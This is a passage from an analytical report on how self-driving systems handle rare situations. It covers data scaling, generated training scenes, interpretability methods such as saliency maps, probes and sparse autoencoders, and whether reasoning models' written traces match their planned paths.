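Their argument starts from the fact that ordinary scenes often allow more than one good action, while a recording contains only the action that one driver chose. Even when a network has learned such a scene perfectly, each new recording of it pushes the network's numbers slightly in a random direction. A rare event always pushes them the same way. If the event makes up a share p of the training examples, its push after T training steps is proportional to pT. The random pushes partly cancel out and add up to about √(T/d), where d is the number of dimensions in the input. Dividing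 one by the other gives

signal-to-noise ratio ≈ p√(Td)

To keep this ratio at a useful level, T has to grow in proportion to 1/p², so an event that is ten times rarer needs about 100 times as much training.

The result depends on a choice by Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, who allow the correct answer for each rare example to be chosen independently at random. What a network learns from one rare example therefore need not help with any other, which amounts to assuming that every kind of event needs its own examples. That assumption may be fair for the worker with the stop sign, but it is a poor one for mattresses and tyres. The result also defines p as the event's share of the training examples, which a developer can increase by showing the network the same rare recording more often. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes a loosely similar practice, in which tools look for rare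 failures and turn them into targeted training.

### Tesla's ten billion miles

Tesla has relied most heavily on the volume of recorded driving. Its *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026) reports 9.2 million cars delivered in total and 1.28 million active subscriptions to Full Self-Driving. In January 2026 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that safe unsupervised driving would take "roughly 10 billion miles of training data" because reality has "a super long tail of complexity", in a post quoted in CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026). His earlier figure was 6 billion, according to Electrek. Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's AI software, added that the tail is "sooo long, that most people can't grasp it", as Teslarati reported.

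A mileage target is hard to justify without knowing the shape of the tail. After 10 billion miles, a fleet facing the lighter of the two hypothetical tails would have encountered all but about 45 of the million kinds of situation, while a fleet facing the heavier one would have encountered fewer than 90% of them.

Tesla's customers passed 10 billion miles with the software engaged in May 2026, and were adding about 29 million a day. Carscoops commented that an unsupervised version still seemed far off. Those 10 billion miles may not be the miles Musk meant, since a mile driven with the software engaged does not necessarily become training data. By December, Tesla was running its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, in Austin and Dallas, and its robotaxis had covered 10 million miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company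 did not make clear whether that total included supervised driving.

In 2025 Elluswamy said that Tesla's fleet generates the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day, from which software selects the most valuable samples, according to Teslarati. At that rate, the fleet would take about two and a half hours to match the driving time in Waymo's whole scaling dataset. Almost all of Tesla's footage must be routine, so its progress on rare situations now depends on the selection rather than the amount of footage. If the software looks for known types of trouble, it will miss unknown ones, much as Uber's list of goals included none for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. A driver suddenly taking the wheel is a more useful signal, because it can reveal a problem that nobody listed beforehand.

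### Generating scenes that no car has recorded

Fleet data can't include an event that no car in the fleet has encountered. In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, a driving simulator for producing such events. A world model is a network that generates how a scene would look and develop.

Waymo's world model builds on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind that learned how scenes look and change from a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce what the sensors on its own cars would record. It generates realistic camera images and also lidar's three-dimensional distance measurements, which ordinary videos do not contain.

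Engineers control the resulting simulation in three ways:

- **Driving actions.** They can make the car do something different from what it did in a recorded drive, for example to find out whether it could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. Simulators that reconstruct a street from recorded images tend to break down when the car strays far from its original route, because no camera captured those views. Waymo's model generates them.
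- **Scene layout.** They can move other road users, redraw the road or change the traffic lights.
- **Language.** They can type a description to change the weather or the time of day, or to create an entire scene.

The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam or phone video into a simulation of what a Waymo car would have recorded there. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a lion, a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus rex, and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture.

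Waymo's announcement includes no figures on how training or testing in these scenes changed its cars' driving. Waymo's recall over a flooded road is a reason for some caution about the floodwater example, since a developer can simulate convincing floods without having prepared its cars for them.

### Turning one camera's view into training data

Liu and colleagues measured the effect on driving of a more modest kind of generation. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLongTail*, start from the observation that people record rare events all the time, but usually with a single camera behind the windscreen. Driving networks typically expect synchronised views from several cameras, so most of this footage is useless to them. OpenLongTail fills in the missing views:

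1. It works out from the video how the camera moved, in real distances, and smooths out the jitter.
2. It estimates how far away everything in the front view is.
3. It projects those pixels to where the side cameras would have seen them. For the rear cameras it uses earlier frames, because a car's rear cameras see what its front camera saw a few moments before.
4. A video-generating network fills in whatever is still missing, one camera at a time. Each new view takes account of views already completed, so that they match where they meet.

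The generated views reproduce a scene's geometry more accurately than its detail. In scenes the model had not been trained on, about 82% of the points matched between two views were consistent with the camera positions, compared with less than 19% for the best rival method. The generated images still differ a good deal, pixel by pixel, from what real cameras recorded.

To test the data, Liu and colleagues further trained Alpamayo R1, an NVIDIA driving model that can reason in words. The model takes four views. Two came from the original front camera, so only the left and right views were generated. They then ran the model in AlpaSim, a photorealistic closed-loop simulator, on 53 rare events such as work zones, unusual vehicles and complicated junctions.

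| Additional training data | Driving score | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 58.8% |
| 10,000 randomly chosen drives | 0.716 | 11.1% |
| Those drives, plus NVIDIA's rare events with generated side views | 0.748 | 0% |
| Those drives, plus NVIDIA's rare events with real side views | 0.764 | 0% |
| Those drives, plus rare events from NVIDIA and Waymo with generated side views | 0.748 | 5.6% |

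From the top row to the third, the score rises by 0.214 and collisions disappear. But the randomly chosen drives account for 85% of that rise and for most of the drop in collisions. The original model may have done badly largely because this setup was new to it, and ordinary driving data was enough to fix that. The collision rates also seem to be based on very small samples (11.1% is 2 in 18), so the final drop to zero may amount to two collisions. The comparison between real and generated side views is more convincing. Their scores are close, which suggests that a developer can get most of the benefit of a rare recording even if it wasn't made with a full set of cameras.

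Adding rare events from Waymo's public dataset improved the score for uncommon vehicles from 0.717 to 0.765, but lowered it for complicated junctions from 0.747 to 0.699. Liu and colleagues looked for the cause in the data. NVIDIA's recordings contained 671 cases in which cones or closures overrode the lane markings, and Waymo's contained 52. NVIDIA's also contained 62 cases of police officers or workers directing traffic by hand, and Waymo's contained none. They conclude that additional data helps to the extent that it resembles the test situations, as the statistical reading predicts. They didn't remove any kind of event from the training data to test how the model would perform without it, so the experiment gives little information about events that nobody has recorded.

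### Does somebody still have to think of the scenario?

In his 2018 talk, Koopman said that simulation "only tests things you have thought of". This objection still partly applies to generated scenes. For example, Waymo simulated a lion because someone asked for one.

Generative simulators reduce how much engineers have to foresee. In an older simulator, an engineer who wanted a lion had to model its shape and program its movements. With a generator, the engineer types a phrase and can then vary the light, weather and road without planning each version. If networks learn about similar things as a group, nobody needs to think of the lion, as long as somebody requests enough large animals. Software could also combine elements at random, and some of the combinations would surprise its programmers.

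Dashcam footage avoids the objection more directly, because it records events that nobody had to imagine. Liu and colleagues applied their method to crowd-sourced dashcam videos and produced plausible surrounding views, but they did not measure whether training on those videos improved driving. Capturing rare events still takes a great deal of footage, though it can come from anyone who has filmed the road instead of from one company's mileage.

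That breadth is also the best reply to the objection that a generator has its own training distribution. Few driving logs contain elephants, but many videos do, and a network trained on those videos can put a convincing elephant on a street. The reply is weaker for anything the videos leave out. Waymo's lidar recordings presumably contain no tornadoes, so the lidar data in its simulated tornado is extrapolated from more ordinary weather, and a car trained on that data will learn any errors in it. Koopman expects generated data to help with some unusual combinations, but thinks its "statistical nature" will limit it, and bets that it will not be sufficient.

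A generated scene also doesn't include the right response. A general penalty for collisions, like the one in ChauffeurNet, is enough to teach the car to keep clear of a lion or a fallen tree. For the worker with the loose stop sign, someone has to specify that the car must wait until the sign turns, and the simulated worker has to turn it at a sensible moment. Generation is therefore likely to help more with strange objects and bad weather than with gestures and signals whose meaning depends on local custom. Brooks's police officer is one of these harder cases, and the 62 recordings of people directing traffic in NVIDIA's data may be more useful than thousands of generated ones in which the gestures mean nothing.

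Training on relevant examples may still not produce the right behaviour. Koopman cites a March 2026 report that a school district had tried to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses, without success. He speculates that end-to-end learning is the cause. Once such a system has learned an unwanted behaviour, engineers may struggle to identify which additional data would correct it, because they don't know what the network learned from its existing data.

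## What a driving network attends to, and how far this can be known

Engineers sometimes find out what a network has learned only after it makes a mistake. In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was teaching a neural network to steer a military Humvee. He drove for a few minutes while the network learned from his steering, then let it take over. This went well until the Humvee suddenly swerved at a bridge, and Pomerleau had to grab the wheel to avoid a crash. Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, a reprint of a 2016 article in *Nature*, explains that the network had been using grassy roadsides to judge the direction of the road, so the bridge confused it.

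Limited training data and the network's opacity both contributed to the swerve. If the practice drives had included enough roads without grass, steering by the grass would have produced errors, and training would have discouraged it. Pomerleau could have added a few bridges to the practice drives if he had known that the network relied on grass. But it steered correctly wherever grass lined the road, so he had no reason to suspect this.

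The network, called ALVINN, was tiny. Waibel, in *ALVINN*, a set of lecture slides, counts 960 pixels feeding 4 internal units, which feed 30 possible steering directions. With a constant added at each stage, that makes

961 × 4 + 5 × 30 = 3,994

adjustable numbers, or weights. TransFuser++, one of the smaller models in the Fail2Drive tests, has nearly 10,000 times as many. Yet even with ALVINN, Pomerleau discovered the role of the grass only by testing the network's responses to many different images.

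Pomerleau (1992) was still optimistic about understanding such systems, and claimed in his doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, that neural networks "are not just black boxes". ALVINN's internal units were connected directly to the pixels, so he could draw each unit's weights as a picture. In a network trained on a single-lane road, one unit's picture showed a road-shaped patch on the left, and the unit's outgoing connections favoured a sharp left turn. Networks trained on highways developed units that located the painted lane markings instead.

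### Why the weights are not an explanation

Reading weights gets much harder when units feed into other units. Suppose, as an invented example, that a network receives the brightness of the grass, g, and of the road, r. One internal unit adds the two, another copies r, and the output subtracts the second unit from the first:

output = (g + r) − r = g

The road has no effect on the output, but an engineer who read the weights one at a time would think it mattered most, because two of the three incoming connections carry r.

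That sum is easy to do by hand, but a modern driving network has millions of weights in many layers. Many of its units also switch off below a threshold, so a connection that matters in one image may do nothing in the next. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, because networks tend to learn more features than they have units. For these reasons, an engineer can't look up the weight for "grass".

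Researchers use three other kinds of evidence, which support different conclusions. In ALVINN's case, a picture that highlighted the grass would have suggested that the grass was worth investigating. A program that could locate the grass from the network's internal numbers would have shown that the network registered the grass, but not that it used the grass to steer. To show that it did, someone would have had to change the grass, or the network's internal record of it, and see whether the steering changed.

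### Highlighting parts of the picture

PilotNet, an NVIDIA research system, steered from a single front camera and had learned from human drivers. In 2017 its developers published a way to make saliency maps for it. Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers*, used the network's five convolutional layers, which look for patterns in small patches of the image:

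1. For each layer, average the activity at each position.
2. Enlarge the average from the top layer to the size of the layer below, and multiply the two, so that only positions active in both stay bright.
3. Repeat this down to the camera image.

The maps highlighted lane markings and the lower edges of cars, but not a crosswalk line that ran across the road. On a street without markings, they highlighted the parked cars along its edge. They also highlighted a partly hidden construction vehicle, although, as far as the developers knew, the training data contained no such vehicle, particularly from that angle.

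Bojarski and colleagues then tested whether the highlighted areas controlled the steering. They selected the brightest parts of the map, widened them by 30 pixels, and moved only the matching parts of the image sideways. Across 200 images, this changed the steering almost as much as moving the whole image. Moving only the background had a much smaller effect.

This is good evidence that the highlighted areas, taken together, controlled the steering in those images. But the test moved all of them at once, along with a margin around them, so it can't show which object mattered. It also doesn't show that PilotNet would have steered safely around the construction vehicle.

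One of the maps highlights grass at the edge of the road. Bojarski and colleagues present this as a sensible cue that human drivers also use. They are right, but the same cue misled ALVINN. The map can't show whether PilotNet would have switched to another cue when the grass ended, which would have required a test on a road without grass.

The method also leaves out part of the network. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) calls the method a heuristic. The survey also distinguishes such maps, which engineers make after training a network, from attention that they build into the network before training.

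In *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, Kim and Canny (2017) built attention into the driving network itself. Their network divided each camera image into a grid of 200 cells and gave each cell a weight, so that the weights added up to 1. It multiplied the information from each cell by that weight before deciding how to steer, so a cell with a weight of zero could not contribute. They trained and tested the network on about 16 hours of driving from three datasets. It predicted the human driver's steering about as accurately as similar networks without attention.

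A high weight shows only that the network passed on the information from a cell, and later layers may not use it. For example, the network attended to trees and bushes in places where road signs often stand. To filter out areas that did not affect the steering, Kim and Canny grouped the highly weighted areas into blobs, blacked out one blob at a time in the camera image, and checked whether the steering prediction got worse. In the two datasets for which they report this, 62% and 58% of the blobs made no real difference to the prediction.

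The filter could discard features the network uses. A network that followed both the grass and a lane marking might steer equally well with either one hidden, and the filter would then discard both. A black patch is also unlike anything on a normal road, so the network may react to the patch rather than to the loss of what it covers. Most of the recordings showed highway driving in clear daytime weather, so the results are weak evidence of what the network would rely on elsewhere.

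### Maps that look right for the wrong reason

People usually judge a saliency map by whether it highlights what they would have looked at themselves. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) used networks that classify pictures to show how unreliable this is.

In one test, researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, until none of the learned weights were left. A map of what the network attends to should then change completely if it reflects what the network learned. In a second test, they shuffled the labels on the training pictures, so that the network could only memorise them. It gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of the training pictures but could only guess at new ones. Its maps should also have looked different from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

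Two of the methods they tested, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, failed because their maps barely changed when the researchers randomised the weights. Plain gradients, which measure how much a small change in each pixel would affect the output, and a coarser method called GradCAM passed both tests. Some other methods gave mixed results, as the numbers in their maps changed but the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several layers.

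Adebayo and colleagues found that the maps that failed looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained network. They traced this similarity, in a network with one convolutional layer, to how the gradient at each pixel depends on which nearby units are active. The pattern of active units is the same across a plain surface but changes at an edge, so edges stand out whatever the weights are.

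This is a particular problem for driving because lane markings, kerbs and the outlines of cars are all edges. An edge detector with no connection to the car's network could probably produce a convincing picture of what the network attends to.

Adebayo and colleagues did not test PilotNet's maps, but the procedure for making them has a related limitation. It uses only the convolutional layers and leaves out the three layers after them, where much of the conversion from visual patterns to steering happens. Replacing the weights in those three layers with random numbers would ruin the steering but leave the map unchanged. PilotNet's maps are credible because of the pixel-shifting test rather than their appearance.

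Researchers still disagree about which methods should fail the randomisation test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's results depend on the task, and that guided backpropagation passes on tasks designed to control for this. It also notes that the correct map is generally unknown. A method can therefore pass the tests and still give a misleading map.

### Finding information inside the network

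A map of the image can't show everything a network may respond to. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, point out that an internal feature may represent the lighting, the weather, the general layout of a scene or the car's own speed, none of which has a specific location in the image. Researchers therefore also study the network's internal numbers directly.

The simplest tool is a linear probe. Researchers record the numbers in one layer over many scenes and fit a weighted sum of them to predict, for example, whether the car is about to turn left. If the prediction is accurate on scenes they didn't use for fitting, that layer contains the information.

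ORION, one of the driving models in Fail2Drive, processes a scene through the 32 layers of a language model and condenses its plan into a list of 4,096 numbers, from which a separate planner draws the path. In *Depth-Wise Probing and Pruning of the Planning Token* (2026), Babu, Coors and colleagues at Bosch and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology used a probe to try to recover the car's navigation command, such as "turn left", from that list after each layer. The language model isn't given the command and has to infer it from the scene. After the first layer, the probe identified the command 97.7% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing among the six options. The 97.7% figure may be too high, because neighbouring frames from the same drive could appear in both the training and the test data.

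Babu and colleagues then gave the numbers from each layer to ORION's own planner. The planner could not draw a good path from the first layer's numbers. Its average error fell gradually through the network and was lowest, at 2.11 metres, after the last layer. When they trained a new program to draw a path from the first layer's numbers, it did much better. The first layer therefore contained useful planning information, but not in a form that ORION's planner could use.

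A successful probe shows what information researchers can extract from a network, but the network may not use that information to drive. For example, a probe might detect a mattress from the network's internal activations even as the car drives straight over it.

### Changing a feature and watching the path

To find out what a network acts on, researchers need to change something inside it. They first need a unit of meaning to change, since single units usually mix several. Two studies in 2026 used sparse autoencoders, a technique that researchers had developed mainly on language models. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites the numbers in one layer, x, as a list of features, z, of which only a few can be active at once:

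x ≈ Dz

Here D is a table, fixed after training, that converts features back into the layer's own numbers. Researchers look at the scenes in which a feature is most active and try to name it. They can then set the feature to zero or increase it, convert the result back, and let the rest of the network run on the altered numbers.

Motzkus and Bernhard did this with GTRS, a model that scores many candidate paths and picks the best. It has separate outputs for different parts of the score, such as avoiding collisions, staying on the road and obeying traffic lights. Among 256 features, they found a group that was active when another car was close ahead. These features affected the collision scores more when the candidate path was likely to hit that car, as they should.

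The same group also affected the traffic-light score. Motzkus and Bernhard attribute this to a correlation in the data, where a car close in front often means that traffic is stopping at a junction. The model was partly using the car ahead as a stand-in for the light. As with ALVINN's reliance on grass, this would work until the correlation failed, for instance at a red light with no other traffic.

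They also identified a feature, number 177, that seemed to harm several parts of the score, and two others that behaved much like it. When they set all three to zero, without any retraining, the results on the NAVSIM benchmark changed as follows:

| Measure (higher is better) | Before | Three features at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
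| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.9987 | 0.9989 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The three features clearly influenced which path the model chose. Adding the sparse autoencoder had already lowered the model's overall score from 0.524, so the gain is about 0.07 over the original model, compared with 0.10 over the model with the autoencoder added. The altered model also drove more cautiously and made less progress. NAVSIM is not closed-loop, so the result can't show whether this caution would leave the car stuck in real traffic.

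Motzkus and Bernhard selected the features for their effect on the scores and did not establish what each one represented. They showed that features inside the model were making it drive worse and could be removed, but an engineer still could not say in which situations those features had worsened its driving.

Removing the rear camera's images from another model, iPAD, did not change its internal features at all. The model had apparently not learned to use that camera because training on this data did not require it. A list of the car's sensors could therefore mislead a reader into assuming that the model can react to a vehicle approaching from behind.

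The second study, *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026), used a simpler driving model with one front camera. It found that groups of features matched the car's intended route (left, right or straight on) with 98.3% accuracy. The model receives the intended route as an input, so finding this information in its features is unsurprising.

A more revealing experiment measured how much the features depended on the camera. The researchers ran each of 9,000 images through the model with three different routes and two histories of the car's movement. About 33% of the variation in the features involved the image, alone or combined with the other inputs. The other 67% came only from the route and the car's past movement. The exact split depends on the routes and histories the researchers chose, and a feature that varies a lot may have little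 effect on the path. Still, a network that relies so heavily on the car's past movement could be prone to the causal confusion that de Haan and colleagues described.

Gagvani and colleagues then compared two kinds of intervention. In one, they used image-editing software to change one thing in the scene, such as turning a green light red or adding a stop sign or a pedestrian, and recorded which features responded. In the other, they increased those features directly and measured whether the model planned to brake more. If a feature represents "reason to stop" and the model acts on it, the two results should agree.

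A feature's response to the edited image and its effect on braking agreed in direction 61% of the time, while chance alone would give about 50%. The correlation between their sizes was 0.172, so the response accounted for only about 3% of the variation in the effect on braking. Some features were much more dependable. Turning up one of them, number 137, increased braking in all 64 scenes tested. But an engineer who saw a feature respond to a stop sign and concluded that it made the car stop would often be wrong.

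Part of the mismatch may come from the edits. In one failed example, the editing software added an oddly placed stop sign, distorted the scene and deleted some parked cars. In another, the new stop sign was clear but the planned path barely got shorter, which looks more like a fault in the driving model. The test was not closed-loop, so it can't show how these changes would affect a whole drive.

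### Do readable outputs make the inside irrelevant?

Defenders of modular systems would say that nobody needs to decode internal features if the car reports what it has detected. The Tempe investigation supports this view, since the NTSB traced the failure through the labels in Uber's log. Motzkus and Bernhard accept that with end-to-end designs, developers can no longer test each module through a clear interface.

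Such interfaces can fail to pass on crucial information when they are designed by hand. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) gives this as the reason NVIDIA's developers left them out of PilotNet. Kim and Canny describe an early network that had to express each scene in a few named quantities, such as the curve of the lane and the distance to the cars in front. This made its control at least 40% less accurate and limited the vocabulary available for explanations. These drawbacks have probably shrunk since then, because several of the better models in Fail2Drive produce readable outputs.

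The bigger problem is that a readable output may come from an opaque process. Uber's log records the label "vehicle", but not which of the woman's features led the software to choose it. Without knowing that, an engineer can't work out which other people the software would mislabel. The log of a past drive also has no entry for an object the car has never encountered.

A driving network can label an object correctly and still act wrongly. TransFuser++, for example, detected a vehicle and planned to drive into it. A model's written reasoning can also fail to match its plan. In an example from *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), a model's explanation stayed correct while its planned path veered off to follow a falsified record of the car's past movement.

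### Can testing replace explanation?

Another reply is that explanations are unnecessary if the car drives well. The computer scientist Pierre Baldi made the general point in the *Nature* article, saying that you trust your brain all the time and "have no idea how your brain works". Driving examiners likewise judge candidates by watching them drive.

Much of the evidence favours this view. Testing measures how the network drives, which a sensible-looking map may not reflect. Testing also exposed ALVINN's reliance on grass, and Fail2Drive found that PlanT 2.0 relied on traffic cones by removing them, without looking inside the model.

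A driving test is weaker evidence about a network than about a person. An examiner who sees perhaps an hour of driving can assume a great deal about the rest, because people are alike in relevant ways. A candidate who stops for a pedestrian in a blue coat will stop for one in a red coat, but the same can't be assumed of a network. Two networks can behave identically on every test and differ as soon as a cue disappears, as would the network that relied on the brake light and the one that relied on the pedestrian.

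Testers can look for such differences by changing one cue at a time, but the number of tests grows quickly if cues can stand in for each other. With 20 cues that are each either present or absent, hiding them one by one takes 20 tests per scene. Covering every combination takes

2²⁰ = 1,048,576

Testers also have to think of a cue before they can test for it. If Pomerleau had listed possible cues in advance, he might well have left out grass.

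Looking inside a network can help most here, because it can suggest a test nobody had thought of. GTRS scored 0.9987 for obeying traffic lights, so nobody could tell from its results that it was partly relying on the car ahead. Scenes without a traffic light also count as obeying the lights, so a network could easily score well despite such a problem. The internal features revealed the link, and a tester who knows about it can stage a red light on an empty road before a real car meets one.

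But this kind of search works best for features that are often active. Motzkus and Bernhard consider it generally infeasible to give every feature a clear meaning. Gagvani and colleagues left 125 of their 384 features out of the grouping because each was active in fewer than 0.5% of scenes, too few for reliable statistics. If the model had a feature for mattresses in the road or a police officer's hand signals, it would probably be one of those 125.

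## Whether general knowledge and reasoning help with unfamiliar situations

A fleet's recordings may contain very few police officers directing traffic, but photographs, videos and written accounts of them are plentiful. Many developers therefore start with a vision-language model, which has already learned from such material, and teach it to drive. They hope it will recognise things no car in the fleet has encountered. Some also have it write a reasoning trace, a short text about the scene and its intended action, before it produces a path. If that text explains the path, engineers can read what the system is responding to instead of working it out from thousands of internal numbers.

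Hwang (2025), a researcher at Waymo, gave two examples of this general knowledge in *Waymo's EMMA*. When Hwang showed Google's general-purpose model Gemini a video of a flock of birds taking off in front of the car, Gemini described the birds and recommended slowing down and staying alert. It also correctly described a clip of a scooter rider slipping on a wet road at night. Both clips were hand-picked, and Gemini only had to describe them and give advice, whereas a car needs a new, precise path several times a second.

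### Turning a general model into a driver

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes how researchers at NVIDIA turned a vision-language model into a driving model:

1. **General training.** They started with Cosmos-Reason, a vision-language model that NVIDIA had further trained on 3.7 million questions about visual scenes, so that it would learn how physical things behave. They added material from fields such as robotics and logistics, along with 100,000 samples about driving.
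2. **Paths.** The model then learned to predict a car's path from recordings. Each path has 64 steps of a tenth of a second, and each step has an acceleration and a curvature, which is how sharply the car turns. NVIDIA's collection covers 80,000 hours of driving in 25 countries.
3. **Reasons.** Next, it learned from 700,000 video segments labelled with reasoning traces. Each trace links a driving decision to its causes, such as slowing down for a pedestrian at a crosswalk. Labellers could cite only causes visible in the two seconds before the decision, so that the model would not learn to explain actions by events that had not happened yet.
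4. **Rewards.** Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded good reasons, paths that matched the reasons, and safe, smooth driving.

The third step partly restores the need to anticipate situations, which learned systems were supposed to remove. Labellers could name any cause, but they had to choose the decision from a fixed list of 15, which has no entry for reversing out of a blocked street.

The model first writes a reasoning trace, and then a smaller network called the action expert produces the car's path by refining random numbers over a few steps. NVIDIA's researchers also tried having the model write the path piece by piece, as it writes text. Only 44% of those paths kept the acceleration comfortable, compared with 97% of the action expert's.

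They measured the value of reasoning by training the same base model with and without reasoning traces. On difficult scenes, the best of the reasoning version's six predicted paths was on average 0.868 metres from the recorded one, compared with 0.994 metres for the other version. In closed-loop simulation of 75 hard scenes, the reasoning version left the drivable area in 11% of scenes, compared with 17% for the other. Close encounters fell only from 4% to 3%, well within the margin of error, and the distance driven between incidents that were the car's fault hardly changed. This comparison isolates the effect of learning to reason, which seems modest. It doesn't measure what general knowledge contributes, because both versions had the same general training.

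### Waymo's fast and slow networks

In the design that Waymo published in December 2025, a vision-language model works alongside a faster network. The faster network, called a "sensor fusion encoder", extracts objects and other information from camera, lidar and radar data so that the car can react quickly. The vision-language model, trained using Gemini, interprets the camera images. Both feed a third component, which predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path.

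Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire ahead. The lanes may be physically clear, so a system that looks only for obstacles would drive past the flames. The rules about solid objects discussed earlier would not help, because recognizing the danger requires understanding the scene. The vision-language model can supply a signal that prompts the car to take another route or turn around.

In its lessons of August 2026, Waymo explained that it doesn't let this model drive alone because vision-language models are "too slow for real-time control" and lack sufficient spatial awareness. Waymo takes only hints from them. Its example is a police officer directing traffic by hand at a collision, which is close to the case that worried Brooks. Waymo describes such situations as far outside the car's standard training data, but gives no figures on how often the hints change a car's path or how often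 they are right.

Alpamayo-R1 takes 99 milliseconds to make each decision on a powerful processor, and a car at 30 mph travels 1.3 metres in that time. The model spends 70 of those milliseconds generating about 40 tokens of text. Larger models take longer, so Waymo uses them to train smaller networks that run in its cars. NVIDIA suggests using its newer Alpamayo 2 Super, which has 34 billion parameters, in the same way.

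A student model may lose some of its teacher's knowledge. If its training scenes include no burning vehicles, it may never learn how the teacher responds to them. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) raises a related problem with methods that use written reasoning in training and then drop it to save time. The faster model may drive better because of that training, but it produces no text to check.

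### What "the training data" now includes

Cummings's juggler may not appear in any company's driving recordings, but the pictures and text used to train a model like Gemini almost certainly include people juggling in the street. Critics who argue that a system can handle only what is in its data must now count this material too, so their argument rules out far fewer situations.

The conceptual reading also becomes harder to test, because nobody can list every concept that appeared in the general training.

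However, a model still has to learn from driving data how its general knowledge should affect its path. A photograph of a juggler, for example, doesn't show what a driver should do about him. *NativeDrive* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that recorded paths alone teach a network little about the structure of a scene. SimLingo was pre-trained on language, yet its performance dropped sharply on Fail2Drive's altered routes, which shows that a model can fail to apply its knowledge to driving. The statistical reading therefore still applies to how a model uses its knowledge, even if that knowledge is very broad.

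### One thousand rare scenes

*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) tested this on recordings of real driving. Its dataset, KITScenes LongTail, has 1,000 nine-second scenes, recorded over two years in and around Karlsruhe, Heidelberg, Mannheim and the Black Forest. The scenes include road closures, accidents, construction zones, bad weather, night driving and overtaking at more than 100 km/h. A model receives camera images, the car's path over the first four seconds and an instruction such as "overtake truck driving on the right", then plans the remaining five seconds.

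These scenes are rare compared with nuScenes, an older public dataset in which about 88% of scenes take place in daylight and about 90% of manoeuvres are driving straight or making an ordinary turn. Night driving therefore counts as part of the long tail, although any large developer has plenty of night-driving data. Wagner and colleagues also tested finished models whose training data they did not control, so their test covers difficult driving but not situations known to be absent from training.

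Distance from a human driver's path is a poor measure of quality when several manoeuvres would be acceptable. Wagner and colleagues instead compare each planned path with three reference paths for the scene, which come from these categories:

| Reference path | Score |
|---|---|
| What the expert driver did | 10 |
| The same manoeuvre at the wrong speed | 7 |
| A reasonable manoeuvre that ignores the instruction | 4 |
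| Leaving the road without crashing | 1 |
| Crashing | 0 |

For the three acceptable categories, the "multi-maneuver score" is

score = s × reference score

where s runs from 0 to 1 and measures how similar the plan is to its closest reference. A plan with s = 0.75 for the wrong-speed path scores 0.75 × 7 = 5.25. Jerky or needlessly winding paths lose up to two points. A plan that resembles none of the references scores 3.5 before those deductions, and one that doesn't fit the car's current motion scores 0.

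The test isn't closed-loop, but Wagner and colleagues compared the score with closed-loop results from a simulator. The correlation was 0.59, so the score accounts for about a third of the variation in those results, compared with about a fifth for the distance from the expert's path.

| Model | Type | Mean score | Median score | Mean distance from expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | End-to-end | 3.29 | 3.50 | 10.90 m |
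| DMAD | End-to-end | 3.52 | 3.50 | 10.04 m |
| Epona | World model | 2.74 | 2.50 | 17.67 m |
| AutoVLA | Reasoning | 3.13 | 2.50 | 22.12 m |
| OneVL | Reasoning | 3.91 | 3.50 | 3.70 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Reasoning | 4.69 | 3.50 | 3.30 m |
| Alpamayo 2 | Reasoning | 5.06 | 3.50 | 2.51 m |

Wagner and colleagues conclude that reasoning models generalise better to these scenes. Three of the four reasoning models do, but AutoVLA scores below both standard end-to-end models. The models also differ in size and training data, so the table can't show that reasoning caused the higher scores.

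The medians are less encouraging, because five of the seven models have a median of 3.5, the score for a plan that resembles none of the references. Alpamayo 2's higher mean therefore comes from the better half of its results. Wagner and colleagues describe the typical plan as safe but ignoring the instruction. That seems generous, because they also note that a plan that matches no reference may break traffic rules.

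General-purpose models provide better evidence that broad knowledge helps. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 4.18, GPT-5.6 Luna 4.05 and Claude Haiku 4.5 3.57, all above UniAD and DMAD. They had no driving-specific training and were given only one front-camera image. They were also given the car's past path, and sensibly extending it may explain part of their success. But stronger general-purpose models were available by late 2026, so these scores may understate what such models can do.

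### Whether the models do what they write

The same experiment tested whether a reasoning trace is a reliable guide to what the car will do. Each trace was meant to state four actions: how the car would steer and how it would change speed, first over three seconds and then over the next two. To identify each action whatever its wording, Wagner and colleagues used a small language model to convert the text into a list of numbers, z. They did the same for a set of standard actions, and chose the action c whose numbers, μ_c, pointed most nearly in the same direction:

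ŷ = arg max_c cos(z, μ_c)

They then used simple rules to identify the actions in the planned path. Their coherence measure is the share of the four stated actions that match the path. They also converted the stated actions alone into a path, using a simple mathematical model of a car, and scored that path.

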